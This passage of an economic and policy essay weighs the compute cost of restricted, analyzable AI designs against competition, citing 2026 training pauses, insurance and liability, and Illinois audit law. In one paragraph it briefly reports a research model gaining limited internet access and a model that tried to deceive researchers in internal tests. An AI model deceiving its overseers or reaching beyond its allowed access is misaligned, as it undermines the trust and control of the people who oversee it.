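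The formula assumes that compute alone determines ability, that k stays the same at every scale, and that the restricted developer spends as much as its rivals. The last assumption matters a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grows by only 49%. A developer with a fixed budget would have to wait nearly six years for cheaper chips to make up for a tenfold penalty.

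Better algorithms can shorten the delay or lengthen it. Suppose they make training three times as efficient each year, on top of fivefold growth in compute. If the improvements work equally well for both designs, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and a tenfold penalty puts the restricted developer about 10 months behind. If they work only for unrestricted models, the restricted developer starts 10 months behind and falls about five months further behind every year. Most researchers work on unrestricted models, so some of their improvements probably won't carry over. Researchers could also find ways to reduce k.

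The formula also leaves out the cost of running the model once it is trained. A weight-sparse model needs extra computation for every answer as well as for training, and cheaper chips reduce a rival's costs at the same rate. The customer would still face a hundredfold difference in computing costs, however long the developer waited. For most products, this difference is a better argument against weight-sparse models than the delay in training.

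These calculations don't apply to many restricted networks, because those networks don't compete with frontier models. A larger language model wouldn't help a drone choose between five advisories, and the 753-parameter credit model was about as accurate as the larger alternative. In such cases, the restricted network may even be cheaper to run.

### The pledge and the pauses of 2026

The remaining step in the argument is that a developer who accepts a penalty loses to one who doesn't. A policy change at Anthropic in February 2026 gives this some support. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

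Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down later that year. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, once the company had strengthened its defences. OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026) reports that the model had failed to follow instructions and tried to deceive researchers in internal tests.

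On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that both companies acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on the resulting "costly delays".

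Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

The delay formula can also be used in reverse to convert the delays these companies have tolerated into compute penalties. At fivefold growth, 14 days correspond to a penalty of about 6%, six weeks to 20%, and 90 days to about 50%. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk" of its lead. Four months correspond to a penalty of about 70%.

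OpenAI has also accepted using more computation to monitor its models. It estimates that its expanded monitoring needs about 20% as much computation as the models being monitored, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, a Russian news report.

These comparisons are rough, because a company whose next training run is delayed can use its chips for something else. Still, the largest factor among them is below 2, while weight-sparse models need at least 100 times as much computation as ordinary models. Competition seems to allow restrictions that need somewhat more computation, which might include a concept layer if Guide Labs' measurements hold at larger scales.

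The pauses are also weak evidence that a company can slow down without losing. They were short, and the two companies slowed down within months of each other. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check when the training would otherwise have started, and that the company kept releasing products. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Anthropic had warned investors in its stock market filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

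A pause is easier to accept than a restricted architecture because the company can end it at any time. The closest thing to an architectural restriction at the frontier is the limit that OpenAI says it put on looping in GPT-6 Astra. The savings reported for looped transformers suggest that giving up looping entirely could carry a penalty of a factor of 2 to 10. OpenAI gave up only part of it, and the size of the resulting penalty isn't known.

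Rivals elsewhere may not slow down. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Amodei as calling a full stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* presents a slowdown as less risky. It estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Limits on compute would therefore shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. A lead of 13 to 14 months corresponds to a penalty of about 6, which is far more than any company has accepted but far less than weight-sparse models need.

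Companies can also compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei warns that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and describes Anthropic's aim as a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gives recruitment as an example. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This might work for readable models too, if enough engineers wanted to work on them.

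### Why a buyer would pay for a proof

Developers compete to supply what buyers pay for, and in some markets buyers pay for evidence. An airline can't use a flight computer that regulators haven't certified, so a developer who refuses to produce the evidence for certification sells nothing, and the others compete to produce it most cheaply. Restrictions reduce that cost, as they did for the Airbus code. Certification favors restrictions only if regulators accept an analysis as evidence and can't get the same assurance from a few easy tests.

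Liability makes the developer pay for accidents. Suppose an unrestricted controller for a chemical plant earns its developer €2 million a year more than a restricted one, but has a 1% yearly chance of causing an accident that costs €500 million. The expected damage is €5 million a year, so a developer that had to pay all of it would choose the restricted controller. But a developer worth only €50 million can't lose more than that. Its expected loss is €0.5 million a year, so it would choose the unrestricted one.

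Compulsory insurance can correct this, because the insurer has to be able to pay and will charge for the risk. The insurer also has a reason to care about analyzability. Suppose an overflow from the water tank whose valve a network controls would cost €100 million. If 1,000 such tanks run for a year without an overflow, the insurer can be 95% confident only that the yearly risk for each tank is below about 0.3%, so the expected loss could still be nearly €300,000 per tank. If there is a proof that the tank can't overflow while the valve works, the main remaining risk is valve failure, for which there may be decades of records, so the insurer can charge less. No comparable proof exists for a language model that gives medical advice, so the insurer has to rely on tests and past claims.

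A large buyer can also write the requirement into its contract. This helps when sellers know more than buyers about how safe a product is. If every seller claims that its network is safe and no buyer can check, careful sellers can't charge more than careless ones. A proof that the buyer can check with its own tool solves this problem for the property proved. A hospital could also require a model whose curves its doctors can read.

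### What the Illinois audits examine

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, the act (SB 315) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. From January 2028, an outside auditor must report each year on whether the developer complies with this part of the law, and assess its internal controls. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeated ones.

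The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from describing how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its procedures work as intended. But the auditor examines the company's procedures, and a company can follow all of them with a model that nobody understands. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework must cover risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, governance, outside evaluations and the company's own use of its models, none of which requires a particular architecture.

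A law that requires companies to be audited against their own promises can discourage ambitious promises. Suppose two developers promise to test, before release, whether their models can help with cyberattacks. Both run the tests and pass the audit. One of them has also spent heavily on a model whose computation people can trace. If that developer had also promised to keep its model traceable, the auditor could have checked that too, but the developer would only have given itself another way to fail the audit.

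The reports might still influence buyers, since developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and a customer could choose the company with the better report. DLA Piper considers it unclear whether they will. The developer decides what to redact, within limits, and the act gives no state body an explicit right to see the full version. The fines are also small for a company such as Anthropic, which Scripps News valued at around $1.3 trillion shortly after its stock market debut.

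Amodei wants federal law to go further, with mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations. Tests would reveal more than an audit of procedures, but they would still cover only a sample of inputs. A law would reward analyzable design more directly if it required developers to answer a specific question for all inputs, such as whether an agent can ever make a large payment without approval. Developers might then find it cheapest to restrict the payment software and leave the network unchanged.
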